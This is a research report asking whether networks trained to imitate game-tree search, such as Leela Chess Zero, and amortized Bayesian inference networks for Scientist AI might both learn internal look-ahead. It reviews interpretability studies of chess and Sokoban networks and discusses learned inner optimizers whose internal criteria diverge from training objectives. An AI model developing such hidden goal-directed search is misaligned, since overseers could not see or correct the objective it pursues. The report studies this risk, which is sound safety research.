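# Distilling game search and amortizing Bayesian inference: does evidence of learned look-ahead carry over?

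## What are the two kinds of training, and why compare them?

Search distillation and amortized inference both train a neural network to give immediately an answer that an explicit computation would reach slowly. In search distillation, the slow computation is a game-tree search. A program explores many possible continuations of a game such as chess or Go, and a network learns to output the resulting move preferences directly. In amortized inference, the slow computation is Bayesian. It assigns a probability to every available explanation of some evidence, and a network learns to approximate those probabilities without going through the explanations one by one. The best-known product of search distillation is AlphaZero, a game-playing program that DeepMind presented in 2017. Amortized inference is central to Scientist AI, a proposal by the deep-learning researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues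 for a powerful AI system that answers questions and has no goals of its own.

The two are worth comparing because researchers found that some game networks, while computing a move, represent moves that would come later in the game, and that these representations affect the choice. If training a network to reproduce the results of a search can leave something like the search inside it, then training one to reproduce the results of Bayesian inference might do so too. A system meant only to estimate probabilities could then end up selecting its outputs for what they achieve. Whether that follows depends a good deal on how each kind of training works.

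### How AlphaZero learns from its own search

The only chess knowledge that Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave AlphaZero was the rules. Everything else comes from a loop between a network and a search. The network takes a board position $s$ and returns two things:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

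Here $\mathbf{p}$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ is a number between −1 (a loss) and +1 (a win) that estimates how the game will end. The network's adjustable parameters, $\theta$, start out random, so its first proposals are uninformative.

A Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) then improves on the proposal. It runs 800 simulations per move during training, each starting from the current position and following moves for both sides down the tree of possible moves. At every position, the search favours moves that it has seldom tried, moves with a high probability according to the network, and moves that have so far led to positions with a high $v$. When a simulation reaches the edge of the explored tree, the network evaluates the position there, and that value enters the averages for the moves that led to it. Promising moves therefore get more and more visits. The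 program needs the rules to work out what position each move leads to and to score any simulation that reaches the end of a game.

The search returns a new distribution over moves, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$, in which each move's probability is proportional to the number of visits it received. Suppose a knight move received 600 of the 800 visits, a queen move 160, and all other moves together 40. The visit-count target is then 0.75 for the knight move, 0.20 for the queen move and 0.05 for the rest. If the network had given the knight move only 0.10 before the search, exploring further raised its probability by 0.65.

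AlphaZero picks its move according to these shares, does the same for the other side, and plays on until the game ends with a result $z$ of −1, 0 or +1. Training then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalizes a wrong prediction of the result. The second is the cross-entropy between the search's distribution and the network's. It is smallest when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares, so in the example it raises the knight move's probability from 0.10 towards 0.75. The last term keeps the parameters from growing large. The updated network then plays the next games, where it improves the search and so provides a better target for training. DeepMind (2017) describes the gain from each iteration as small for AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero. But there are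 many iterations, and AlphaZero's chess training used 44 million games over nine hours.

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) developed much the same scheme for the board game Hex. They call the tree search the expert and the network the apprentice. The apprentice learns to imitate the expert, and the expert then uses the apprentice's quick estimates to search better.

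A network can also learn from searches it took no part in. This matters because researchers have looked hardest for look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine modeled on AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) note in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that the version they studied learned by supervised training on an earlier model's searches. It had the usual training targets, which Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) describe in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* as visit counts for the move probabilities and the final result for the value. But the network's own play did not generate the games it learned from, so any look-ahead it has cannot result from shaping its own training games.

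### What makes Bayesian inference expensive

Bayesian inference starts with hypotheses. Each has a prior, its probability before the evidence comes in, and a likelihood, the probability that the evidence would occur if the hypothesis were true. The posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account, is proportional to the product of the two. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, the paper that set out Scientist AI, illustrate the difficulty with wet grass. It is easy to say how probable wet grass is if it is raining. Going backwards, from the wet grass to the rain, is harder:

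$$P(\text{rain} \mid \text{wet}) = \frac{P(\text{wet} \mid \text{rain})\,P(\text{rain})}{P(\text{wet})}$$

The trouble sits in the denominator. $P(\text{wet})$ is the total probability of wet grass from any cause, so computing it means adding up all the alternatives. With three alternatives and some invented numbers, the sum is easy:

| Explanation | Prior | Likelihood of wet grass | Product | Posterior |
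|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.180 | 0.61 |
| No rain, sprinkler on | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.080 | 0.27 |
| Neither | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.035 | 0.12 |

The products add up to 0.295, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior. But real questions leave a lot unstated. It may have snowed or sleeted, and the sprinkler may be on a timer that someone forgot to set. Each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the number of cases, so thirty give more than a billion.

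In Scientist AI, the hypotheses are whole theories about how the world works. A theory's prior shrinks exponentially with the number of bits needed to write it down, which favors simple explanations. To answer a question, the ideal system would average the predictions of every theory, weighted by posterior probability. Nobody can enumerate the theories, so a real system has to approximate the average.

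One standard method is Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves repeatedly from one hypothesis to a slightly altered one so that, in the long run, it visits each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability. It needs only the product of prior and likelihood, not its sum over all hypotheses. Jain, Deleu and colleagues (2023) explain in *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* that MCMC breaks down when the good hypotheses form small groups far apart, because the time to get from one group to another can grow exponentially. The whole computation also has to be repeated for each new question.

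Amortized inference does the heavy computation once, during training. In the grass example, one could draw the weather and the sprinkler at random from the prior, draw the state of the grass given both, repeat this many thousands of times, and train a network to predict the weather from the grass. The network that minimizes the average cross-entropy gives rain a probability of 0.61 when the grass is wet, because it rained in 61 percent of the simulated cases with wet grass. Nobody has to compute the sum. A network trained in this general way is called an inference network.

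Jain and colleagues propose using a GFlowNet when hypotheses are large structured objects, such as diagrams of cause and effect. A GFlowNet is a network that builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. If the score is prior times likelihood, a perfectly trained GFlowNet samples from the posterior. In the 2025 paper, Bengio and colleagues emphasize that such an objective has a single correct solution, and that only computing power limits the number of training examples, since a model of the world can generate them.

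### The proponents' own comparison with Go

Advocates of inference networks were the first to compare them with game-playing networks. In the blog post *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, Bengio and Hu wrote that a trained inference machine "can amortize search in a large solution space", quickly supplying answers that a compute-intensive search at run time might otherwise have found. Their example was Go, which has a few simple rules but takes a very large network to play at champion level.

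The 2025 paper spells out the analogy. The rules of Go, which fit on a page of code, correspond to the world model. Optimal play corresponds to exact inference, which is computationally out of reach. A big network such as AlphaGo's, which is a strong approximation to optimal play, corresponds to the inference network. The parallel extends to the training data. A Go program that only imitates human experts learns to play like the best humans, but one that generates games from the rules can surpass them. An inference network could likewise be trained on generated situations that are rare or absent in real data.

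There is also a parallel at run time, where Bengio and colleagues suggest refining the inference network's quick answers with further computation, much like AlphaGo's tree search or the chains of thought of recent language models. The extra computation would generate explanations that allow a more accurate probability estimate. This search would be deliberate and visible, whereas the worry about hidden agency concerns search that the network might learn during training without anyone intending it.

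Bengio and colleagues use the analogy to argue that describing how a world works takes far less information than answering questions about it. Treating optimal play as a kind of inference is harmless for that point about data. It is less so for safety, because optimal play is play that wins, while a posterior favours no outcome in this sense. The 2025 paper counts a chess program as goal-directed because the program prefers winning to losing, and counts a classifier trained on log likelihood as not goal-directed. So Bengio and colleagues have not conceded that inference networks would pursue goals, but their analogy makes it hard to dismiss the evidence from games as irrelevant to their proposal.

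### From look-ahead to hidden agency

The argument from games to inference networks uses three ideas that are easy to confuse. Learned look-ahead is an internal representation of future steps that causally affects the network's present output. Internal search is a stronger claim, that the network internally generates several candidates, scores them and selects among them. Agency, in the sense that matters for safety, is a tendency to choose outputs for their effects on the world, and it is hidden agency if the designers never specified it. A chess network looks ahead if it represents the checkmate that follows a knight sacrifice and this representation affects its move. If it also compares that line with two others and picks the best, it searches. Neither case shows that the network would choose a move for its effects outside the game.

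With those terms, the worry runs as follows.

1. *Game networks trained on the results of search have learned to look ahead.* Jenner and colleagues found look-ahead in Leela, and Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, traced it up to seven moves into the future. The test of this premise is what experiments have shown game-playing networks to compute, and whether that includes search.
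2. *Inference networks also compress a costly computation into a fast one.* This is true as a description, but the likeness may be shallow. It depends on how the two training targets differ and on what an opponent changes, given that a game search must reckon with hostile replies and a sum over explanations need not.
3. *So inference networks may come to search internally.* Here the questions are whether sampling from a posterior can require look-ahead at all, and whether anyone has found look-ahead or search in networks trained to infer or predict.
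4. *Internal search may bring hidden agency.* This turns on whether it matters that an inference network gets no training signal from the effects of its answers, on whether search inside such a network would amount to agency, and on what happens if a user asks it how to reach a goal.

The move from 2 to 3 is weak as it stands, because it needs to rest on something more specific than compression. Scientists also train networks to replace computationally intensive physical simulations. Those networks compress a computation too, but that alone is no reason to expect them to generate candidates and choose among them.

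Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, offer a candidate. They are the main source of the worry that a trained network might itself be an optimizer, by which they mean a system that internally searches a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Their argument is that a search procedure can be a very economical way to store complicated behaviour. Suppose that training has a total amount $P$ of optimization to spend and must prepare a network for $N$ situations, each of which needs a different response. Training can tune responses directly, or it can spend $f(x)$ on building an internal search that contributes an amount $x$ in every situation. Each situation then receives

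$$\frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

As $N$ grows, the directly tuned share shrinks while the contribution of the search stays the same. They therefore predicted, years before anyone examined Leela's internals, that a network able to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search.

If the model is right, it applies well beyond games. A general inference network would face a combinatorially large number of different questions, so its $N$ would be enormous. But Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and they also say that limits on running time should favour heuristics worked out in advance over search at run time. Amortization aims to answer within such a limit. The limit evidently doesn't rule out look-ahead, since Leela looks ahead within a single pass through 15 layers, but it leaves little room for a long search.

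Step 4 also has a gap. An internal search needs a criterion for scoring its candidates, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that training could instil one that agrees with the intended criterion on the training data but diverges from it elsewhere. They assume that search is enough to produce coherent objectives, though they say in a footnote that this is unclear. An inference network might well search for the hypothesis that best fits the evidence, and that criterion doesn't specify any outcome that the network's answers should bring about.

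Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) address this objection in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, the current version of the Scientist AI proposal. They do not rule out that an "emergent inner optimizer" could generalize in goal-directed ways that the training objective never rewarded. Their defence relies on consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what the network's deployed outputs bring about. They claim that serious harm would take a coordinated pattern of errors that nothing in such training directly favours, and from this they derive a bound on the probability of a dangerous predictor. Step 3 therefore remains possible, and their case depends mostly on step 4.

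## What have game-playing networks been shown to compute?

A network trained on the results of a search plays far worse alone than it does combined with the search. The clearest measurement comes from AlphaGo Zero. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues entered its network in a tournament, where it played without search and always made the move it gave the highest probability. The network alone reached an Elo rating of 3,055, and the full program reached 5,185. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of winning by about ten. If that rule holds across a gap this wide, the network alone would beat the full program about once in 200,000 games.

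Part of the gap between the network and the full program comes from search time. The full program had five seconds per move in the tournament, while a search in the first training run took about 0.4 seconds, so the network was compared with a longer search than the ones it had learned from. The network had also learned a good deal, since its rating alone was just below the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat the European champion in 2015 and that ran its search on 176 graphics processors.

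Leela's network is also strong without search, and Jenner and colleagues give it a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. But Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, warn that such ratings depend heavily on the opponents. Another network that plays without a tree search earned 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 in a tournament of chess programs.

Miłosz and colleagues also tried to add some of the missing strength by training Leela's strongest released network further on games against itself in which neither side searched. They did this because visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for a player that can't search afterwards. After about 2,000 training steps, the share of 100,000 puzzles the network solved rose from 93.9 to 94.9 percent, and it played about as well as before or slightly better. The run was short, but its results don't suggest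 that the missing strength is easy to add.

These ratings don't show how a network picks its moves. It might look ahead, or it might recognize from the current position that a certain kind of knight sacrifice usually works. Telling the two apart requires experiments on the network's internals.

### A future move inside Leela

Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind language models, and it handles the 64 squares of the board much as those models handle words. Each square has its own list of numbers, called activations, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which carry information from one square to another. At the end, the score of a move depends only on the activations of two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that something similar holds for moves further ahead, so that the activations of a future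 move's squares would contain information about that move.

They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best line of at least three moves: the player's move, the opponent's reply and the player's follow-up. They removed puzzles that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since shallow rules of thumb probably suffice for those, and puzzles that Leela itself got wrong, since there was no reason to expect it to represent the right line internally. This left 22,500 puzzles. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it, and then a rook gives checkmate on h4.

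Their main method was activation patching, which measures how much a network's output depends on one particular piece of its internal state. It takes three runs:

1. The network processes the original puzzle.
2. It processes an altered board, for instance with one piece removed, on which the winning move no longer works.
3. It processes the original puzzle again, but the experimenters overwrite the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board.

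If the winning move loses probability in the last run, the overwritten square held information that the network needed. Jenner and colleagues chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network, to isolate what Leela does that the weaker one doesn't.

They measured the loss in log odds, $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, where $p$ is the probability of the winning move. Overwriting the landing square of the follow-up (h4 in the example) in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, which takes a probability of 50 percent down to 13. For comparison, they took the most damaging of the other 61 squares in each puzzle, leaving out the altered square and the landing square of the first move. The average loss was 0.55, which takes 50 percent down to about 37. So overwriting a square that matters only because of what will happen there two moves later did much more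 damage, on average, than overwriting even the most damaging of the 61 others.

The effect is largest at the altered square in early layers, at the follow-up square in the middle layers, and at the first move's landing square in the last layers. One attention head stood out as a candidate for carrying information from the follow-up back to the move the network is about to make. In L12H12 (head 12 of layer 12), the link from the follow-up square to the first move's square was the largest of 4,096 possible links in 29.8 percent of puzzles. Setting this link to zero reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Cutting the other 4,095 links together had a much smaller effect.

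Other heads seem to work out what the follow-up would achieve. Jenner and colleagues identified 78 heads whose links resemble the moves of a knight, bishop or rook. When the follow-up was a rook move, they blocked the rook heads from sending information from its landing square, so that the network could still represent the rook on h4 but not what it attacks from there. Across the piece types, blocking the matching heads lowered the log odds of the correct move by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of the puzzles whose best line continued past the follow-up. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

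Finally, they trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a particular fact from a network's activations. It predicted the follow-up move correctly in 92 percent of puzzles. The same kind of probe was right in only 15 percent when trained on a copy of Leela with random parameters, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. The patching results are stronger evidence, because a probe can find information that the network never uses, but the probe results agree with them.

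*Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (2026) adds probe results from a very different network, an image generator that draws its chess move onto a picture of the board. It was trained to produce only that move, but probes could still identify the squares of the opponent's reply and of the follow-up, most easily halfway through the network. Networks of more than one architecture therefore seem to represent future moves, although these probes don't establish that the image generator uses them.

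The evidence on Leela meets the definition of learned look-ahead. Jenner and colleagues tested only for that, following a single line of play in each puzzle, and left open whether Leela compares several lines.

### Longer lines and rival moves

Cruz studied both the length and the number of lines. He counts both sides' moves, starting with the one the network is choosing, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. The evidence for the seventh move is weak, since probes read its landing square with low accuracy, though still better than on a random network. The fifth move has a clear causal effect in some kinds of puzzle and almost none in others. These results suggest that the signal fades out at seven moves, rather than that Leela routinely calculates that far ahead.

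All of Cruz's results depend on the kind of puzzle. He sorted puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 matters most when the opponent captures the piece that just moved and the follow-up lands on a different square, as in the knight sacrifice above. When all three moves land on different squares, patching any single head has little effect. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while a neighbouring head, L12H17, matters more when it doesn't. This affects how to read the earlier result, because the filtering favoured this kind of capture. The first move and the reply share a landing square in 83 percent of the filtered puzzles, against 47 percent of the original ones, and Jenner and colleagues found weaker effects in the rest.

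So Leela seems to have something more like a collection of specialized parts than one general routine for looking ahead. Some of the parts are reusable, since the arrangement of squares that engages L12H12 on the first three moves also engages it on the third to fifth. Cruz concludes that he can't tell true planning from sophisticated pattern matching, and the two may not be cleanly separable here. If a head has learned that a sacrifice is worth more when the capture would open a line for a checking rook, the network represents a future move and uses it without any general ability to simulate a game.

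To study rival moves, Cruz collected 609 puzzles in which Leela divides its probability about equally between two first moves, each with its own follow-up. Overwriting the follow-up square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Leela must therefore have information about both lines at once, and how promising each line is affects which move it chooses.

This is closer to internal search than anything else found in a chess network, but the network doesn't have to compare the two lines to produce it. The move probabilities must add up to one, so whatever weakens one move strengthens the other. L12H12 also appears to carry information back along each line separately.

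Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, found a similar separation in a newer Leela network. They approximated its layers with components that each respond to something recognizable, such as a square where the player's queen could give checkmate. They suppressed these components one at a time and recorded which candidate moves lost or gained probability. The chains of components behind different candidates ran largely in parallel, and information about each move gradually gathered on that move's squares. They connect this with the output stage, which scores each move from its start and destination squares.

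Together, these results suggest that Leela scores candidate moves side by side, with a little look-ahead feeding into some of the scores, and plays the move with the highest score. This is internal search in a trivial sense, since every network that rates all legal moves has candidates, scores and a selection. A more demanding test would be whether Leela generates different continuations of the *same* first move and lowers that move's score when one of them refutes it. Neither Cruz nor Lin and colleagues show that Leela does this.

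One position from Lin and colleagues casts doubt on whether Leela looks ahead reliably. White can checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gives this move a probability of 28.8 percent and another capture 35.8 percent. Lin and colleagues trace this to components that overweight one pawn's defensive role. Even a search one move deep that checked for mate would have found the checkmate.

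### Solutions that the network drops

Sandmann and colleagues found that such failures are common and many follow a pattern. They applied the network's final output stage to the activations of earlier layers, a technique known as the logit lens, to see which move Leela would play if the computation stopped there. Playing strength rises very unevenly across the layers. In a tournament between versions of Leela stopped at different layers, the one stopped after layer 11 (counting from 0) rated 1,117 Elo, and the complete 15-layer network rated 2,268. The network thus gains more than half its rating in the last three layers. L12H12 also delivers its information there, though that may be a coincidence.

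In many puzzles, a middle layer ranked the winning move first but the final output did not. Sandmann and colleagues call these forgotten puzzles. Using Jenner and colleagues' filters, but selecting for such cases, they collected 8,648 of them, compared with 23,601 that Leela solved. They repeated the earlier experiments to test whether look-ahead had failed in these positions and the middle layers had been right by luck. As before, patching the follow-up square caused an unusually large drop in the winning move's remaining probability, and cutting the one link in L12H12 lowered the move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Probes read the follow-up with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent in solved puzzles. Look-ahead was therefore still working, though with somewhat smaller effects, and something else outweighed it.

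A preference for safe play seems to outweigh the winning move in the forgotten puzzles. The winning line involved a sacrifice in 87.3 percent of them, and in 68.3 percent Leela replaced the winning move with a quiet one, neither a check nor a capture. To test this explanation, Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations in the next-to-last layer so that the network put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. With this steering, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the best setting gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

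That is good evidence that the preference for safety matters, but perhaps not that steering simply uncovers an answer the network had already computed. With the same shift, Leela also solved 34.4 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved. The shift may make Leela favor riskier moves in general, which helps in puzzles because the winning move is so often a sacrifice. Sandmann and colleagues note that they can't say how the network implements the preference.

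Leela learned to match a search rather than to solve puzzles, but that does not explain why it failed on the forgotten puzzles. When Sandmann and colleagues ran the training search on them, it put 93.1 percent of its visits on the winning move on average, and that move was the most visited in 99.4 percent of the puzzles. A network that reproduced its target perfectly would therefore have solved nearly all of them. Positions like these were probably too rare in training for the habit of safe play to do much harm. Overall, the final layer helps a great deal, adding about 600 Elo in the tournament.

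They also found that in 97.0 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value estimate was better for the position after the winning move than for the position after the move it chose. A search one move deep that compared these two estimates would therefore have corrected almost every mistake. The single pass that chooses a move evidently does nothing equivalent in these cases. Look-ahead is one of several influences on Leela's output, and the others often outweigh it.

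How much look-ahead contributes to Leela's ordinary play is unknown. Every result on Leela so far comes from tactical puzzles, most of them selected for difficulty. Even the general set consists of positions with one clearly best line, which many positions in real games lack. Puzzle skill is also a poor guide to playing strength. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a version of their network on puzzles alone, it made the largest tactical gains of any they tested but lost roughly 260 Elo. Leela could depend heavily on look-ahead in sharp positions and hardly at all in quiet ones, and these experiments wouldn't detect the difference.

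### Planning without a search to imitate

Leela learned from the output of a search, but experiments on the puzzle game Sokoban show that a network can learn to look ahead without such training. The player walks around a small grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box pushed into the wrong corner can make the level unsolvable, and a good first push may depend on what has to happen dozens of steps later.

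The network in these experiments uses a design called DRC, which DeepMind researchers introduced in 2019. It learned from reward alone, gaining 1 point for placing a box on a target and 10 for finishing the level, and losing 0.1 at every step. It has no built-in model of the game, and its training used no search. Unlike Leela, it has a memory that lasts from one step to the next, and it runs its three layers three times before each step. It can therefore keep working on a plan while it plays.

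Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They trained probes to decode, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes' outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

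To test whether the agent acts on these routes, they built levels with a short and a long route to the same place. The agent normally takes the short one. They then used the directions that the probes had learned to change the agent's activations, marking the squares of the short route as never to be used and the first square of the long route as the next to enter. Depending on the layer, the agent then solved the level by the long route in 90 to 99 percent of cases, compared with around 30 percent for random changes of the same size. Rerouting a box worked in 56 to 81 percent of cases, compared with 4 to 32 percent for random changes.

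These levels were hand-made, with 25 layouts of each type plus their rotations and reflections. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, 2024) ran a harder test on standard difficult levels with their own copy of the network. Changing a box's planned direction changed its actual direction 49 percent of the time. The figure rose to 82 percent when they tried all alternative directions and counted a success if any worked without obviously ruining the level. Their probe predicted box moves 50 steps ahead with at least 90 percent accuracy, much further than anyone has traced look-ahead in Leela.

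The plans develop in a way that resembles search. Bush and colleagues saw routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. They compare this to a parallel version of bidirectional search, a standard planning method. In some levels, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. These observations are qualitative, but the plans also improved measurably when they held the agent still for five steps and let the network keep computing.

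Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that early in a level the agent often walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Its plan improves faster during these circles than at other times. When they forced it to wait for six steps at the start, about three quarters of the early circles disappeared. The circling therefore seems to give the agent time to plan, and training on reward was enough to produce it.

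It was at first unclear whether this amounts to search. The 2024 study defined search much as this report defines internal search, and concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. Taufeeque and colleagues couldn't find an internal value attached to each plan. The extra time a level required also didn't match the number of positions that A\*, a classic search algorithm, would have to examine.

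A year later Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked at the network's weights directly and came to a different view. They found that certain parts of its memory, which they call path channels, each stand for one direction of movement. High activation at a square means that a box or the agent will move from there in that direction. The plan takes shape in four steps:

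1. The network marks the first squares of possible routes next to boxes, targets and the agent.
2. Learned weights extend each route square by square, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. They prefer straight lines and turn mainly when the way ahead is blocked.
3. Obstacles produce negative activation, which spreads back along a route and erases it, so that an alternative can take over. This does the work of backtracking.
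4. Where two routes conflict on a square, each suppresses the other, and the one with the stronger activation survives.

To check that the path channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what these channels had stored from earlier steps. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6 percent. Doing the same to the remaining channels reduced it by 10.5 percent. There are 59 path channels and only 37 others, but erasing a random 37 path channels still reduced the share by 41.3 percent. Four other networks trained from different starting points had the same mechanisms.

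On this account, the Sokoban network generates alternatives, gives them strengths and keeps the strongest. This is internal search in a fairly full sense, and more than anyone has found in Leela. It is looser than a tree search because the alternatives are pieces of routes, not complete plans, and a route's strength isn't a forecast of the points it will earn. Taufeeque and colleagues think the strength resembles such a forecast, because targets raise it and obstacles lower it, but it doesn't reflect the penalty for each step. The network favours short routes only because they connect a box to its target sooner and so get established first.

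They present this as the first clear example of what Hubinger and colleagues warned about, an agent that pursues a goal by optimizing internally. As predicted, its internal criterion differs from the reward used to train it. The difference is harmless here because the two nearly always favour the same route and the criterion refers only to things within the grid.

A network can therefore learn to plan without a search to imitate. It may not need memory either, since both groups also report plans in a more conventional Sokoban network that has none. It is harder to say what is necessary. In both chess and Sokoban, players do worse if they ignore what comes later. The training signal also depends on the outcome in both cases, directly through Sokoban's reward and indirectly through Leela's visit counts, which come from a search that favours winning lines. Nobody has yet trained the same network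 on the same game with a signal that doesn't depend on outcomes, so the experiments can't separate the influence of the game from that of the training signal.

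## How do the two training targets differ?

One can compare the training signals of game networks and inference networks on paper, even though no experiment has yet isolated their effect. Their loss functions need not differ. AlphaZero's policy loss is a cross-entropy, and so is the loss of a network that learns to infer the weather from wet grass. For a target distribution $t$ and a network output $p$,

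$$-\sum_i t_i \log p_i = H(t) + \mathrm{KL}(t\,\|\,p)$$

The entropy $H(t)$ depends only on the target, so training can lower the loss only by reducing the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far $p$ is from $t$ and is zero only when the two are equal. If the target is (0.28, 0.50, 0.22), the network receives the same correction whether these are shares of search visits or probabilities of hypotheses. GFlowNets use other losses, which are equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning, but those are also smallest at the desired distribution. Any difference between the targets must therefore come from how the numbers arise.

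### What visit counts approximate

AlphaZero's designers worked out by hand the rule that decides which move the search tries next. Grill and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that this rule approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let $p_a$ be the probability the network gives move $a$ before the search, and $q_a$ the average value that the search has found for it. The visit shares approximate the distribution $y$ that maximizes

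$$\sum_a q_a\, y_a - \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y)$$

The sum is the expected value of a move drawn from $y$. The other term is a penalty for leaving the network's original proposal, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The solution is

$$y_a = \frac{\lambda\, p_a}{\alpha - q_a}$$

where $\alpha$ is the number, larger than every $q_a$, that makes the probabilities add up to one. A move gets a large share if its value is high or if the network already favored it.

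Visit shares approach this solution because the search always takes the move with the highest score, which is the move's value plus a bonus that shrinks with each visit. Grill and colleagues prove that an extra visit to this move raises the objective fastest. *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (Frankston and Howard, 2026) describes the exact solution as essentially the distribution at which all the scores are equal. If the values stay constant, a move's visit share differs from the exact solution by at most $(A-1)/(A+N)$, for $A$ legal moves and $N$ simulations. With 30 legal moves and AlphaZero's 800 simulations, the difference is at most 3.5 percentage points.

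Grill and colleagues also replaced visit counts with the exact solution in a small version of MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that learns its own model of the game. On the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the exact solution led to much higher scores than visit counts with 5 simulations per step, but only slightly higher scores with 50. With 5 simulations, most of the gain came from using the exact solution as the training target. This fits the idea that visit counts are a coarse version of the exact solution, since five visits are too few to show fine distinctions among up to 18 actions.

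### The same form as Bayes' rule

AlphaZero's penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,y)$. With the two distributions swapped, so that the penalty is $\mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,p)$, the solution becomes

$$y_a \propto p_a \exp(q_a/\lambda)$$

This has the form of Bayes' rule: a prior times a weight, rescaled to add up to one. Bayesian inference can in turn take the form of an optimization problem. The posterior is the distribution $y$ over hypotheses $h$ that maximizes

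$$\sum_h y_h \log P(\text{data} \mid h) - \mathrm{KL}(y\,\|\,\text{prior})$$

*Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) traces this result to work from 1975. The result means that the posterior balances fitting the evidence against staying close to the prior. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) proves that the solution is unique, and notes that without the penalty for moving away from the prior, all the probability would go to the hypotheses that make the evidence most likely. Without its own penalty, the search objective would likewise put all the probability on the highest-value moves.

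Suppose three options have prior probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and weights 0.2, 0.6 and 0.4. Multiplying each prior by its weight gives 0.10, 0.18 and 0.08, and dividing by their sum, 0.36, gives 0.28, 0.50 and 0.22. The options could be hypotheses, with likelihoods as weights, or moves with values of 0, 0.55 and 0.35. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the exponential form turns these values into weights in the ratio 1 : 3 : 2, the same ratio as the weights above, and only the ratio matters. AlphaZero's own formula turns the same values into 0.29, 0.50 and 0.20, so the direction of the penalty makes little difference here. It matters more when $\lambda$ is small, because the exponential form then nearly eliminates the weaker moves, while AlphaZero's formula leaves each of them a share roughly proportional to $\lambda$.

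The shared form is not enough to make the visit shares represent beliefs. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (McAlinn and Takanashi, 2026) proves that a distribution of the form prior times exp(−loss) is a Bayesian posterior only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, apart from its scale and a term that is the same for every hypothesis. The test is to add up each hypothesis's weights over all possible data. The total must be the same for every hypothesis, because each hypothesis's probabilities over the possible data sum to one. If a distribution fails the test, McAlinn and Takanashi call it a decision posterior, meaning a randomized rule for choosing something.

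Visit shares belong in that category. The value of a chess move isn't the probability of any evidence unless one invents an event such as "success" to serve as the evidence, which amounts to asking how to reach a goal. If the knight move receives 0.75 of the visits, the search ran three quarters of its simulations through that move, which doesn't mean the move has a 75 percent probability of being best.

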